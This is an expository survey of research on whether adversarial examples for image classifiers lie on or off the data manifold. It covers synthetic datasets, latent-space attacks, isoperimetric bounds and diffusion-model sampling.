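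The network had two hidden layers and saw 50 million different points in training. It made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere, so its true error rate is very probably below 3 in 10 million. Gilmer and colleagues then searched along the spheres for errors. Each step moved a point in the direction that raised the network's loss, then rescaled it to its original distance from the origin, so the point stayed on its sphere and kept its label. The search found errors close to random points. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

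A simpler network shows how errors can be so near and yet so rare. It works only with squares, so its boundary is an ellipsoid, the set of points where

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

The zᵢ are the coordinates of a point after a rotation, and the αᵢ are learned in training. The squared coordinates add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one, so the network classifies every point correctly only if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.69 (about 0.59) and 1. For a random point on the inner sphere, each square is roughly 1/500, so the weighted sum is close to the average of the αᵢ, and values that are too high cancel values that are too low. But if one αᵢ is 1.2, the sum is 1.2 for the inner-sphere point on that axis, and the network assigns that point to the outer sphere. After training on a million points, well over half of the αᵢ were outside the permitted range, yet the estimated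 error rate was about 10⁻¹¹ or lower.

With an unlimited supply of fresh points, the same network learned 500 correct values and no errors remained. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method, based on which points lie within a set distance of each other. With a modest amount of data, it gives a classifier for the spheres that is nearly perfect, even under attack. So errors are not inevitable on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues used an isoperimetric inequality to prove that if a classifier errs on a given share of the sphere, most points on the sphere must be near an error. In fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors, though it may have missed some.

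This experiment shows that adversarial inputs exist on the data manifold, and it nearly rules out that they occur with appreciable probability. It is weaker evidence about images, because nobody can look at a point in 500 dimensions and see that the network's answer is absurd.

### Letters from known fonts

Stutz and colleagues made an image dataset with a known manifold, called FONTS. A program takes one of the letters A to J from one of 1,000 fonts, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates it by random amounts, and draws it at 28 by 28 pixels. The code of an image consists of the letter, the font and these amounts. Every drawing step is differentiable, so a gradient search over the code is possible.

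An ordinary attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The nearest image on the manifold with the same letter and font was almost always the untouched original. The distance to the manifold was therefore nearly as large as the whole change, which means the attack had moved the image off the manifold almost at right angles.

The right angle between the attack's change and the manifold is partly expected, because a letter in a given font can vary in only six ways while the image has 784 pixels. Even a random pixel change would have only about 9% of its length along the manifold. But the attack follows the classifier's loss, so it could have redrawn the letter slightly if that had been an efficient way to fool the network.

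To look for errors on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues changed the code instead:

maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y) over ζ, with every |ζᵢ| ≤ η

Here z is the code of a test image with label y, dec is the program that draws the image, f is the classifier, and L is the loss, which is high when f is confident in a wrong answer. The limit η was 0.3. The search adjusts only the transformation, so the letter stays the same. The search found images that fooled the classifier, but they were much harder to find than with pixel attacks. These images were visibly shifted or rotated versions of the originals.

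Adversarial inputs on the manifold also became rarer as the classifier improved. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images, and with more images, the success rate of the latent search fell along with ordinary test error. The success rate of pixel attacks on normally trained networks hardly changed.

### Is on-manifold robustness just generalisation?

Stutz and colleagues concluded from this pattern that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new images of the same kind. They argue that an on-manifold adversarial example could appear in the real data, so misclassifying it is an ordinary generalisation error.

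This seems right as a description of the kind of mistake, but a low test error does not guarantee that searches for adversarial inputs will rarely succeed. The spheres network had no measurable test error, yet it had errors near most points. The correlation in FONTS holds for networks whose test errors are common enough to measure.

Training a network on these images tests more directly whether they are ordinary errors. If they are, the training should improve accuracy on ordinary images. Stutz and colleagues trained a network on the worst images that the latent search could find near each training example, repeating the search as the network changed. On FONTS, this substantially lowered ordinary test error, especially when there were few training images. Pixel-based adversarial training, by contrast, needed roughly one and a half to two times as many images to reach the accuracy of normal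 training. The off-manifold account explains this difference, since the pixel-based method requires the network to learn responses to noise patterns that never occur in the data.

The benefit shrank when Stutz and colleagues had to learn the manifold. They trained a separate VAE-GAN, which combines the two kinds of generator, for each class. The benefit remained on a learned version of FONTS and, to a lesser degree, on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, the benefit faded and the link between latent attacks and test error was weaker. They attributed this to generated images that were not close enough to the classifier's real errors. On CelebA, a set of faces, most of the images the attacks found were not realistic, though the attacks still succeeded less often as test error fell.

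One control supports their explanation. They replaced the learned generator with the same six transformations used for letters, and searched for the most damaging shift, shear, scale or rotation of each training image. The improvement on Fashion-MNIST returned, and it was larger than with random transformations. So it appears that the idea does work on clothing and that the learned generator caused the earlier failure.

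### When the best classifier is known too

Stutz and colleagues show that pixel attacks leave the manifold, but not whether any classifier could have resisted them. To answer this, Richardson and Weiss (2020) generated 15 two-class datasets of somewhat blurry faces and digits in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*. They fitted a mixture of thin, nearly flat Gaussians to the real images of each class and sampled new images from it. The density of each class is therefore known at every point in pixel space, and the best possible classifier picks the class with the higher density.

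When the clouds were all equally thin, this optimal classifier was robust. For smiling against unsmiling faces, an attack had to change an image by 3.14 on average, measured in Euclidean length, and the change was clearly visible. A change of 0.86, which is almost invisible, was enough to fool a convolutional network trained on the same images. Fooling a support vector machine, an older method that tries to keep its boundary far from the examples, took a change of 2.23. The convolutional networks were accurate but fragile in all 15 cases, and raising the number of training images to a million did not make them significantly more robust.

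The attack could change any pixel, so these results concern images just off the manifold. They indicate that the networks are vulnerable because of how they learn. The data can also cause vulnerability. When Richardson and Weiss added a broad cloud of outlying points to each class, even the optimal classifier became vulnerable.

### Curves that cross themselves

On both the spheres and the letters, the classes lie on separate pieces of the manifold, so no image is halfway between two of them. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, chose a task in which the classes touch. Each image shows a curve, and the classifier has to say whether the curve crosses itself. The curve is a sum of 300 waves,

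(x(t), y(t)) = Σ (aᵢ, bᵢ)·sin(ωᵢt + φᵢ), with t from −2 to 2

and its code consists of the 1,200 numbers aᵢ, bᵢ, ωᵢ and φᵢ. The program marks 100 points along the curve, joins them with straight lines, checks by computation whether any two lines cross, and draws the points as an image of 60 by 60 pixels. A gradual change to the code can pull a loop open until the crossing disappears, so the true boundary between the classes runs through the latent space.

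A ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, classified 98.75% of new images correctly after training on 66,355,200 images, each used once. Reaching that accuracy does take this much data, since training on about 2 million images gave 97.95% and training on about 33,000 gave 89.35%.

The latent search tried nine sizes of change and recomputed the true label after each. At the most damaging size, accuracy was 94.8%. Larger changes lowered accuracy less because they often changed the true label too, or made the curve easier to read. A pixel attack with a Euclidean length of 0.15, too small to notice easily, cut the same network's accuracy to 12.86%.

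The contrast favours the off-manifold account, and a poor choice of limit is unlikely to explain it, because Kindermans and Staats took the worst of nine latent sizes. The latent search still roughly quadrupled the error rate, from 1.25% to 5.2%, and it may have missed some errors. Because the label check has no gradient, the search could only follow the classifier's loss. In an accurate classifier, following the loss tends to move the image across the true boundary, where the classifier's new answer is correct.

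### Are the remaining errors excusable?

Kindermans and Staats measured an image's difficulty by the smallest change to its code that would change its true label. They guided the search for that change with a second network, trained on curves made from polynomials, to avoid inheriting the tested classifier's errors. Of ordinary images, 6% lay within 0.01875 of the boundary between true labels, compared with 53% of the test images that the classifier got wrong.

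The errors from the latent search were closer to the boundary than ordinary images but further away than ordinary mistakes, and in the published examples the crossings are hard to see. Kindermans and Staats call such errors excusable. Errors from pixel attacks were spread like ordinary images and included many obvious crossings. A few of the errors that persisted in their experiments lay relatively far from the boundary, and Kindermans and Staats accept that these may be truly adversarial.

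This finding cannot apply to the spheres, because no path along a sphere leads to the other class, so no error there is a borderline case. Whether on-manifold errors are excusable depends on the data, particularly on whether the classes meet.

Kindermans and Staats also retrained the network with random noise on every pixel, to "inflate" the manifold until it included the attacked images. Under the same pixel attack, accuracy rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were close to the true boundary. They attributed 92% of the successful attacks to images leaving the manifold.

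In 3,600 dimensions, noise of the strength used in training nearly always has a length close to 4.8, so almost no training image lay within 0.15 of its clean curve. Although the attacked images were inside the inflated manifold, the network had not been trained on images like them and must have generalised from much noisier ones. The result shows that training around the manifold removes most of the weakness, which fits the off-manifold account but doesn't prove it.

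Kindermans and Staats named several limits of their results. At 120 by 120 pixels, accuracy rose to 99.59% and the strongest latent attack lowered it only to 98.62%, but the ordinary network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. Noise training still helped, giving 96.50% accuracy against an attack of length 0.15. But with four times as many pixels, the same change per pixel has a length of 0.30, and accuracy against an attack of that length was 88.52%. The training set was also about 55 times the size of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. Labels of natural images are also less clean. For example, one ImageNet picture prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries. Kindermans and Staats expect that classifiers of natural images would still have adversarial examples even with more and cleaner data.

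### Rendered objects

The results are less reassuring for three-dimensional objects. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered about half a million images of objects from 11 categories, choosing the camera and lights at random from known ranges. Their search started from an image the classifier got right and varied the camera or the lights within those ranges. It needed no gradients; it tried a batch of settings, kept those that hurt the classifier's performance most, and drew the next batch around them.

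A search for small camera movements that fool a ResNet18 succeeded in 71% of cases, with an average change in camera parameters of 1.83% of their range. For a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, it succeeded in 85% of cases with an average change of 1.34%. Lighting changes worked less often, in 42% of cases for the ResNet18 and 65% for the transformer.

All of these images lie on the data manifold, and errors are also common among random samples, so the evidence supports all three meanings of "contain". But that is partly because the classifiers were poor. The ResNet18 classified only 75% of fresh images correctly and the transformer 58%, and when errors are this common, a search near a correctly classified image will often find a misclassified one. These results don't contradict what Kindermans and Staats found for a nearly perfect classifier.

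Madan and colleagues also tested more accurate networks, which correctly classified over 99% of points drawn uniformly from two separate boxes. The search still found an error near almost every point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the data needed almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions 10 million points were not enough. Adding 20,000 of the errors to a training set of 100,000 did not help, in contrast to the result on FONTS. The difference may be partly because Stutz and colleagues repeated their search throughout training, while Madan and colleagues added one fixed batch.

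### The case for more on-manifold errors

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, argue that explaining adversarial examples as off-manifold has drawn attention away from errors on the manifold. They used natural images, where the manifold has to be approximated, and compared an attack on the pixels with a search through a generator's latent codes. The figures are the target classifier's accuracy.

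| Images and training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. For normally trained networks, their figures support this only on CIFAR-10, where the difference is two percentage points. Their table does show that networks trained to resist pixel attacks have little protection against latent ones, as Song and colleagues had also found.

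Even that comparison depends on how large the changes are allowed to be. The limits they used for MNIST, 0.3 on pixel changes and 1 on latent code changes, have no common scale, and they chose the latent limits by the quality of the resulting images. Each image's label is the class the generator was told to make, so some of the "errors" may be bad pictures. Kindermans and Staats recomputed every label and found a far weaker latent attack. Their data also differed, so the labelling may not explain the whole gap, but their result is a reason to doubt that all the failures in the last column are the classifier's.

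A second attack, which used no generator, restricted pixel changes to the directions in which images of a class vary most, or to those in which they vary least. On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network was 12% accurate when the attack used the 500 most variable directions and 22% accurate when it used the 500 least variable. Xiao and colleagues treat the most variable directions as the manifold. But these directions span a flat space of 500 dimensions, which is much larger than the curved surface of roughly 20 dimensions estimated for a CIFAR-10 class, and most points in that space look nothing like photographs.

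Xiao and colleagues knew the manifold exactly only in a theoretical case, where each class was a Gaussian cloud confined to a flat subspace. For that case, they proved that changes along the subspace raise the loss by a finite amount, while changes that leave it can raise the loss without limit. The loss here measures how well a model fits the data, so the proof doesn't establish how often the model assigns wrong labels.

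They also repeated the training experiment of Stutz and colleagues on a larger scale. Training on latent attacks raised accuracy on unperturbed images from 74.72% to 78.10% on ImageNet, but lowered it from 91.80% to 78.93% on CIFAR-10. Such training therefore does not always improve generalisation when the manifold is only approximate.

### Larger models

Recent work with larger classifiers adds evidence for the off-manifold view. Salvatore and colleagues started from random static and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. They estimated the dimension of the "cat" region from how the variation among the resulting images spread over different directions. The region had about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and over 130,000 of 150,528 for an ImageNet network. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text,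 gave similar results even when the text was gibberish. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, about 250 for the most robust.

If the region for every class nearly fills pixel space, part of each region will lie close to any photograph. However, the measure partly restates the weakness it is meant to explain. Random static already varies in every direction, so a network will receive a high score if slight changes to the static are enough to make the network assign it to a class. None of these images came from a search along the manifold, so they provide no evidence about errors there.

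Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) ran a large test in which the true labels are certain. In *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, they attacked two detectors of AI-generated images, one built on CLIP and the other on a ResNet50. They kept the image generator, Stable Diffusion, and its text prompt fixed and changed only the starting noise. Every image produced this way is generated, so its true label is "generated", and the set of images the generator can produce is the data manifold for that class.

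Both detectors recognised the images made from the initial random noise as generated. Within 100 search steps, and often after only about ten, Zhou and colleagues found images that passed as real for each of 1,000 prompts. They collected six such images per prompt, and training the detectors on these 6,000 images made them better at recognising the output of other generators. Stutz and colleagues saw a similar benefit on FONTS, with a much smaller system.

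The result shows that adversarial inputs exist on a known manifold, but not that they occur with appreciable probability. They also differ from the usual adversarial inputs because people cannot see the true label, and a picture that the detector classifies as real may look real to them too.

Repeating the curve experiment for a large classifier of everyday objects would require images that are more realistic than curves but whose geometry is still controlled. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) provides image sets designed to meet both requirements, densely sampled along each direction of variation. So far, its demonstrations cover how well generative models fit a manifold, but not where classifiers make mistakes on one.

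## Must such images exist?

No general theorem shows that a generator must be able to produce an image that a given classifier gets wrong. A classifier could in principle label every legitimate image in a generator's range correctly, and a search of the latent space would then find no errors. Mathematicians have proved that if misclassified images make up even a small share of a generator's random output, most of its other images have latent codes close to that of a misclassified image. Showing that the images also differ little in their pixels requires an assumption about the generator, and some of the theorems concern changes of label that need not be mistakes.

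### Why a few errors are close to almost everything

Let A be the set of latent codes whose images the classifier gets wrong, and let μ be the probability that a random code falls in A. Now enlarge A to A_r by adding every code within distance r of it. For standard normal codes, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s, sets a minimum on the probability of the enlarged set:

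P(A_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so that Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

The formula comes from the half-space, the part of the latent space on one side of a flat boundary, as in the earlier example of a classifier that errs whenever the first number in the code is too high. If the classifier errs on 1% of codes, the threshold is 2.33, and a step of length 3 reaches it from any code whose first number is above −0.67, which covers about 75% of codes. The inequality is exact for a half-space, and no other shape covering the same share of codes grows more slowly when extended by the same distance. So if a classifier errs on 1% of random codes, at least about 75% of codes lie within distance 3 of an error, however the errors are scattered through the latent space.

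In a latent space of 512 dimensions, a typical code has length √512, or about 22.6, and two random codes are about 32 apart. A step of 3 is therefore small, about 13% of the code's length. The number of dimensions does not appear in the inequality, but it determines how large a step of 3 is relative to a typical code. In two dimensions, a typical code has a length of only about 1.4, so a step of 3 could change it into almost any other code.

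Even a very low error rate leaves many codes close to an error. If 1% of codes give errors, at least half of all codes lie within a distance of 2.3 of a code that does. If only one code in a million gives an error, at least half still lie within 4.8, which is 21% of a typical code's length. Gilmer and colleagues' proof for concentric spheres works the same way.

But a random step will rarely reach the error. In 512 dimensions, a random step of length 3 typically changes the first number in the code by only about 0.13. This helps explain why random noise rarely fooled Buzhinsky and colleagues' face classifiers.

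The inequality assumes, rather than proves, that errors have appreciable probability, which is one of the three meanings of "contain". If μ is zero, Φ⁻¹(μ) is minus infinity and the guaranteed minimum is zero, so the inequality cannot show that any errors exist. It also describes the generator's own images, and applies to the data manifold only as far as the generator is accurate.

### Counting changes of label instead of errors

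*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) removes the need for a known error rate. It uses the distance from an image to the nearest one that the classifier labels differently, whether or not either label is right. Any classifier that assigns at least two labels across a generator's output has boundaries between those labels.

For each label i, take A to be the codes that receive some other label. Enlarge A by r and subtract A itself. What remains is the set of codes with label i that lie within r of a different label. Adding up over all the labels gives

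P(label changes within r) ≥ Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + r) − Φ(aᵢ)], where Φ(aᵢ) is the share of codes that do not receive label i.

With two equally common labels, at least half of all codes lie within 0.67 of a code with a different label. The distance falls to 0.36 with ten labels and 0.20 with a thousand. These bounds hold for every classifier and every generator with normally distributed codes, smooth or not.

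They say nothing yet about pixels. A generator could turn neighbouring codes into completely different pictures, and then a short step in latent space would be a large change to the image. The full theorem therefore has a smoothness condition,

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖),

where g is the generator and ω is an increasing function that caps how far apart two images can be, given the distance between their codes. In the simplest case ω(t) = L·t, and L is called a Lipschitz constant. A code that lies within r of a change of label then gives an image within L·r of one. If no label covers more than half of the images, at least 83% of them lie within 2L of a change of label. Whether 2L is small depends on the generator. If one rescales the images so that they are about as long as their codes, 2L has to be compared with 22.6 for a 512-dimensional code.

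Fawzi and colleagues trained GANs with 100-number codes on SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, and estimated ω by searching near each of 100 random codes for the neighbour whose image differed most. The table gives how large a change is enough to alter the labels of a quarter of generated images, as a percentage of the typical length of a code or an image. The theorem guarantees that, for any classifier, a change no larger than the limit is enough.

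| Data and classifier | Change to the code | Change to the image, within the generator's range | Any change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, limit for any classifier | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, limit for any classifier | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

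In latent space, the real classifiers come within a factor of about two to five of the limit, so simple geometry explains much of why their boundaries are so close. In pixel space, the limit is 12 to 17 times the change needed to fool them when the altered image must stay within the generator's range, and up to 500 times the change needed when any alteration is allowed. Part of this gap may come from the estimate of ω, which reflects the generator's fastest rate of change and so tends to make the limit too high.

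Two further results show how much of the weakness is avoidable, and the first concerns the shape of the boundary between labels. A flat boundary in latent space keeps codes as far from a change of label as the inequality allows, while a boundary broken into many pieces can leave them much closer. If two labels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, in cells of side 1 in a 100-dimensional latent space, at least 63% of codes lie within 0.01 of the other label, compared with 0.8% for a flat boundary through the middle.

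The other result is that any classifier f can be turned into one that tolerates arbitrary changes at least half as large as those f tolerates within the generator's range. The new classifier gives each image the label f assigns to the nearest image in the range, so the two agree on every generated image. If changing a generated image by a distance s changes the new classifier's label, then by the triangle inequality some generated image within 2s of the original has a different label under f. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary Wide ResNet tolerated changes within the range about 30 times as large as arbitrary ones. The theorem shows that a gap of this size is a property of the trained network and not an unavoidable consequence of the data.

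### The nearby boundary may be the true one

None of this proves that the classifier makes a mistake. Suppose a generator draws a dog whenever the first number in the code is positive and a cat whenever it is negative, and the classifier labels every picture correctly. Half of all codes then lie within 0.67 of a change of label, as the theorem requires, but the label changes only where the picture changes from one animal to the other.

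Fawzi and colleagues generalize this point in the same paper. They prove that when two classifiers rarely disagree, most images have a small change that alters both classifiers' labels. They present this as an explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks, but the proof allows any rule that assigns labels to images, so the second classifier could be a human observer. If a network disagrees with people on 5% of generated images, and no class is close to half of the data, then at least 73% of images have a change of length 2L or less that alters both the network's label and the human one. The theorem therefore guarantees changes that people would also notice as a change of class.

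Fawzi and colleagues accept that if natural images came from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space, small changes would shift people's judgements too. So if people are robust to small changes, natural images cannot come from such a generator. The argument would not apply if, for example, each class had its own generator, because changing the latent code would then never turn an image of one class into an image of another.

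Human judgements are less stable than researchers had assumed. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered photographs by a Euclidean distance of up to 30, where two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random changes of that size do not affect what people report. To find more effective changes, they ran a standard pixel attack on an adversarially trained network. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories.

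About 90% of people's answers no longer matched the category of the original photograph. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same size designed using an ordinarily trained network had almost no effect. The brief exposure does not seem to explain the results, because they were similar for viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

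A change of length 30 is small compared with the distance between photographs, but it is visible. Spread evenly, it alters every pixel value by about 8% of its range, more than twice the 8/255 customary for CIFAR-10. When most people call the altered dog a cat, it makes more sense to say that the picture now resembles a cat than that they are all wrong. The experiment did not restrict the altered pictures to any generator's range, so it is not direct evidence about learned manifolds, but it does weaken the assumption that small pixel changes leave an image's true label unchanged. Gaziv and colleagues leave open whether every photograph can be altered in this way, and their 60% success rate suggests that not every category can be reached with a change of this size.

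### A linear score and a generator that keeps its promise

Song and colleagues gave a different explanation of why latent search succeeds, and theirs does concern true errors. They consider a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a score s. They assume that the score is nearly linear in the code, s(g(z, y)) ≈ w·z + b, and that the generator is ideal, so that g(z, y) always shows class y. If each of the m numbers in a correctly classified code moves by a small amount ε in the direction that pushes the score towards the wrong answer, the total shift is ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights in w, which is roughly ε·m if those sizes are around 1. When the code has many numbers, this can be enough to change the answer.

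A linear score again makes the error region a half-space. If all 512 weights have size 1, the score of a random code has a standard deviation of 22.6. Moving every number in the code by 0.1 can shift the score by 51.2, or 2.26 standard deviations, and the length of that step is also 2.26. By the isoperimetric inequality, no other boundary is more robust for a given error rate. A nearly linear score makes errors easy to search for because the same direction works from every code, but a more curved boundary with the same error rate would put the average code closer to an error.

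Together, the assumptions imply that such images exist. A linear score that depends on the code at all is positive for some codes and negative for others, so if the true class never changes, the classifier must be wrong for one of the two groups. The misclassified codes could still be so far from the origin that random sampling would never reach them.

The argument therefore depends on how realistic the two assumptions are, and the assumption about the generator is more doubtful. Latent searches often reach regions of latent space where the generator has had little training, and the workers rejected more than a tenth of the digit images.

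Song and colleagues also tried to show that when the classifier disagrees with the generator's intended label, the classifier is more likely to be wrong. A generator turns a few numbers into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. For a random matrix with independent, bounded entries, they prove a limit on the average change per output when each input changes slightly. The limit is lower when there are few inputs and many outputs, as in a generator. They acknowledge that their assumptions are strong and that they have not proved that the result extends to nonlinear networks.

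Even if the comparison held, it would settle little, because an average over pixels is a poor guide to meaning. Closing one gap in a 5 turns it into a 6 while changing little of the picture.

### How robust could a classifier be?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, applied the isoperimetric inequality to errors rather than changes of label. They gave each class its own generator and assumed that it produces only that class. Since a step in latent space can no longer change the true label, any wrong answer it leads to is a mistake. If the classifier errs on a share Rᵢ of the images of class i, and Lᵢ limits how fast that class's generator changes, then the share of class i images within pixel distance ε of an error is at least about

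Φ(Φ⁻¹(Rᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ)

They estimated Lᵢ by drawing 1,000 codes, comparing the image of each with those of 2,000 neighbours, and recording the steepest change. One generator made handwritten digits, and the other was BigGAN, a large GAN for photographs, restricted to ten ImageNet classes and reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. For BigGAN's images of jeeps, the estimate was 14.5, so a pixel distance of 3 corresponds to a latent step of only 0.21. A step that short raises an error rate of 15% to about 20%, so the inequality allows a classifier that errs on 15% of ordinary images to be right on about 80% of images under attack.

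Trained classifiers fell far short of that limit. The table compares the limit with the best of the robust networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on the generated images. Each figure is the share of images that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may change the pixels by the stated length. The limits assume error rates of 1.5% for the digits and 15% for the photographs.

| Generated images | Length 1 | Length 2 | Length 3 |
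|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, theoretical limit | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Digits, best trained network | 94.8% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| Photographs, theoretical limit | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| Photographs, best trained network | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |

Sampling can miss the steepest change, so the estimates of Lᵢ are probably too low. Higher values would raise the limit and widen the gap. But the limit is only an upper bound that classifiers may be unable to reach, so the gap alone does not show that better training would close it.

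Zhang and colleagues searched the latent space for errors whose images lay within the same pixel distance of the original. They found far fewer than the unrestricted pixel attack did, and for the photographs the resulting robustness was close to the theoretical limit. A hypothetical second classifier could repeat a trained network's mistakes on the generator's range but be right everywhere else. It would be only as vulnerable to arbitrary pixel changes as the trained network is to changes within the range. So if the latent search found nearly all the errors there were, much greater robustness to arbitrary changes is possible in principle. But the search was difficult and could get stuck, which would have made the networks look more robust than they are.

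Zhang and colleagues conclude that the earlier claims of inevitability do not apply to real image distributions. Their evidence comes from the low-resolution output of two GANs, and real photographs could vary in ways those generators missed. In that setting, the result fits the off-manifold account, in that most of the errors a pixel attack finds are not forced by the geometry of the images, and most lie outside the image distribution.

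### Do the classifier's own regions have to cross the manifold?

The theories so far start from the data. Salvatore and colleagues start from the classifier and the nearly full-dimensional regions of pixel space that it assigns to each class. They call the region for class c the network's perceptual manifold,

{x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

They measure its dimension with the participation ratio, (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ², where λⱼ is the variance of their samples along the jth principal direction. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and equals the number of pixel values if they vary equally in all directions. They call the gap between the dimension of these regions and the far lower dimension of natural images "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension.

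A simplified model shows why this should make a network fragile. The model treats the region as an ellipsoid of dimension d in a D-dimensional pixel space and gives its distance from a random point. Each of the D − d directions that the ellipsoid does not extend into adds 1/6, on average, to the squared distance. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of low dimension to about 50 for one of full dimension. Real networks followed the same pattern, and natural images were slightly closer to the region than static was. In the most robust networks, the regions of lowest dimension even contained recognisable animals. One of these networks had a "deer" region with a participation ratio of 80.

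A region for the wrong class can pass close to every photograph without containing any photographs, or any images from a particular generator. In the two-pixel example, the classifier sign(x₁ + 10·x₂) labels half of the plane "negative". That region is two-dimensional and comes within 0.05 of the real picture (0.5, 0), but it contains no real picture whose true label is positive. Whether a region meets a learned manifold depends on where the region lies, which can't be determined by counting dimensions.

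If a continuous generator can produce one image that a classifier confidently mislabels, it produces such images with nonzero probability, because the classifier's confidence changes continuously with the pixels. The isoperimetric inequality then gives the minimum share of the generator's input codes that lie within any given distance of a code that produces such an image.

### Existence and reach

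A search may also fail to find errors that exist. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) gives a general mathematical framework that separates whether errors exist from whether an attack finds them. For every image on the data manifold, the framework describes the smallest change that would make the classifier stop labeling it correctly. The share of images for which that change is at most δ is the vulnerable mass at budget δ. The framework separately describes the path that a particular attack takes, which can be much longer than necessary if the signal it follows, such as a gradient, points in a poor direction. Editing a latent code is one kind of attack the framework covers. The face editor for which random sampling beat a guided search is a practical example of a method failing to reach errors that exist.

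Huang also derives how the vulnerable mass grows with the budget. Under regularity assumptions, increasing the budget by a small amount t adds mass proportional to t^γ, where γ = (m − d)/β. Here m is the dimension of the data manifold, d is the number of directions along it in which the required change stays the same to first order, and β describes how steeply the required change rises in the remaining directions. At an ordinary smooth boundary, γ is 1, so the added mass is proportional to t. The paper is purely theoretical, and calculating these exponents for a classifier of photographs would require knowing the data manifold.

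Vulnerable mass can be high even when a classifier makes no errors on the manifold. With the classifier sign(x₁ + 10·x₂), a budget of 0.05 makes 38% of real pictures vulnerable, although the classifier labels every real picture correctly. Every successful change moves a picture off the line on which real pictures lie. If the attack has to stay on the line, the same budget can change the classifier's label for only 4% of pictures, by moving them across x₁ = 0, where the true label also changes.

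## What changes when the generator is a diffusion model?

The isoperimetric inequality starts from the share of a generator's random samples that a classifier gets wrong. That share is also the main thing to find out for a diffusion model, because such a model can in principle produce nearly any image, and the existence of a misclassified one therefore means little. Most published searches steer the model with the target classifier's gradient. They nearly always find misclassified images, but steering changes how often such images appear, so a high success rate doesn't show that the unsteered model produces them with appreciable probability. A search that only rewrites the prompt comes closer to measuring that probability.

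### Sampling by repeated denoising

Training mixes each real image x₀ with a known amount of noise,

x_t = a_t·x₀ + b_t·ε

where ε is standard normal noise, t is the noise level, and the weights a_t and b_t shift from all image to nearly all noise as t rises. A network learns to predict ε from x_t. Its prediction ε̂ also gives an estimate of the clean image, (x_t − b_t·ε̂)/a_t.

When the noise is heavy, many different pictures could lie beneath it, and the estimate is a blur of them all. The sampler therefore takes only a small step towards the estimate and then runs the network again. In the standard version, each step is

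x_{t−1} = m_t(x_t) + σ_t·z

where m_t(x_t) is a slightly cleaner image calculated from the prediction, z is fresh noise and σ_t is its size. Early steps mostly settle the layout of the picture, and late ones its fine detail.

To get a picture of a particular class, the user supplies a label or a text prompt y. Most systems exaggerate its effect by running the network both with and without the prompt and combining the results:

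ε̂ = ε(x_t) + ω·[ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t)]

With ω = 1, this is the ordinary prediction for y, but values around 7.5 are common. Collins, French and colleagues (2025) point out in *NatADiff* that with ω above 1, sampling no longer reverses the noising process exactly, although the pictures often look better. So even in normal use, a text-to-image model doesn't sample from exactly the distribution it learned. Below, "unguided" means only that the target classifier's gradient isn't used.

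### Nearly every image is possible

Normal noise has positive density everywhere, so a sampler that adds it at each step gives every arrangement of pixels a positive density, including static and every norm-bounded adversarial example. If the deterministic sampler follows a unique path both forwards and backwards from any point, every image has a starting noise that produces it, as in a normalising flow.

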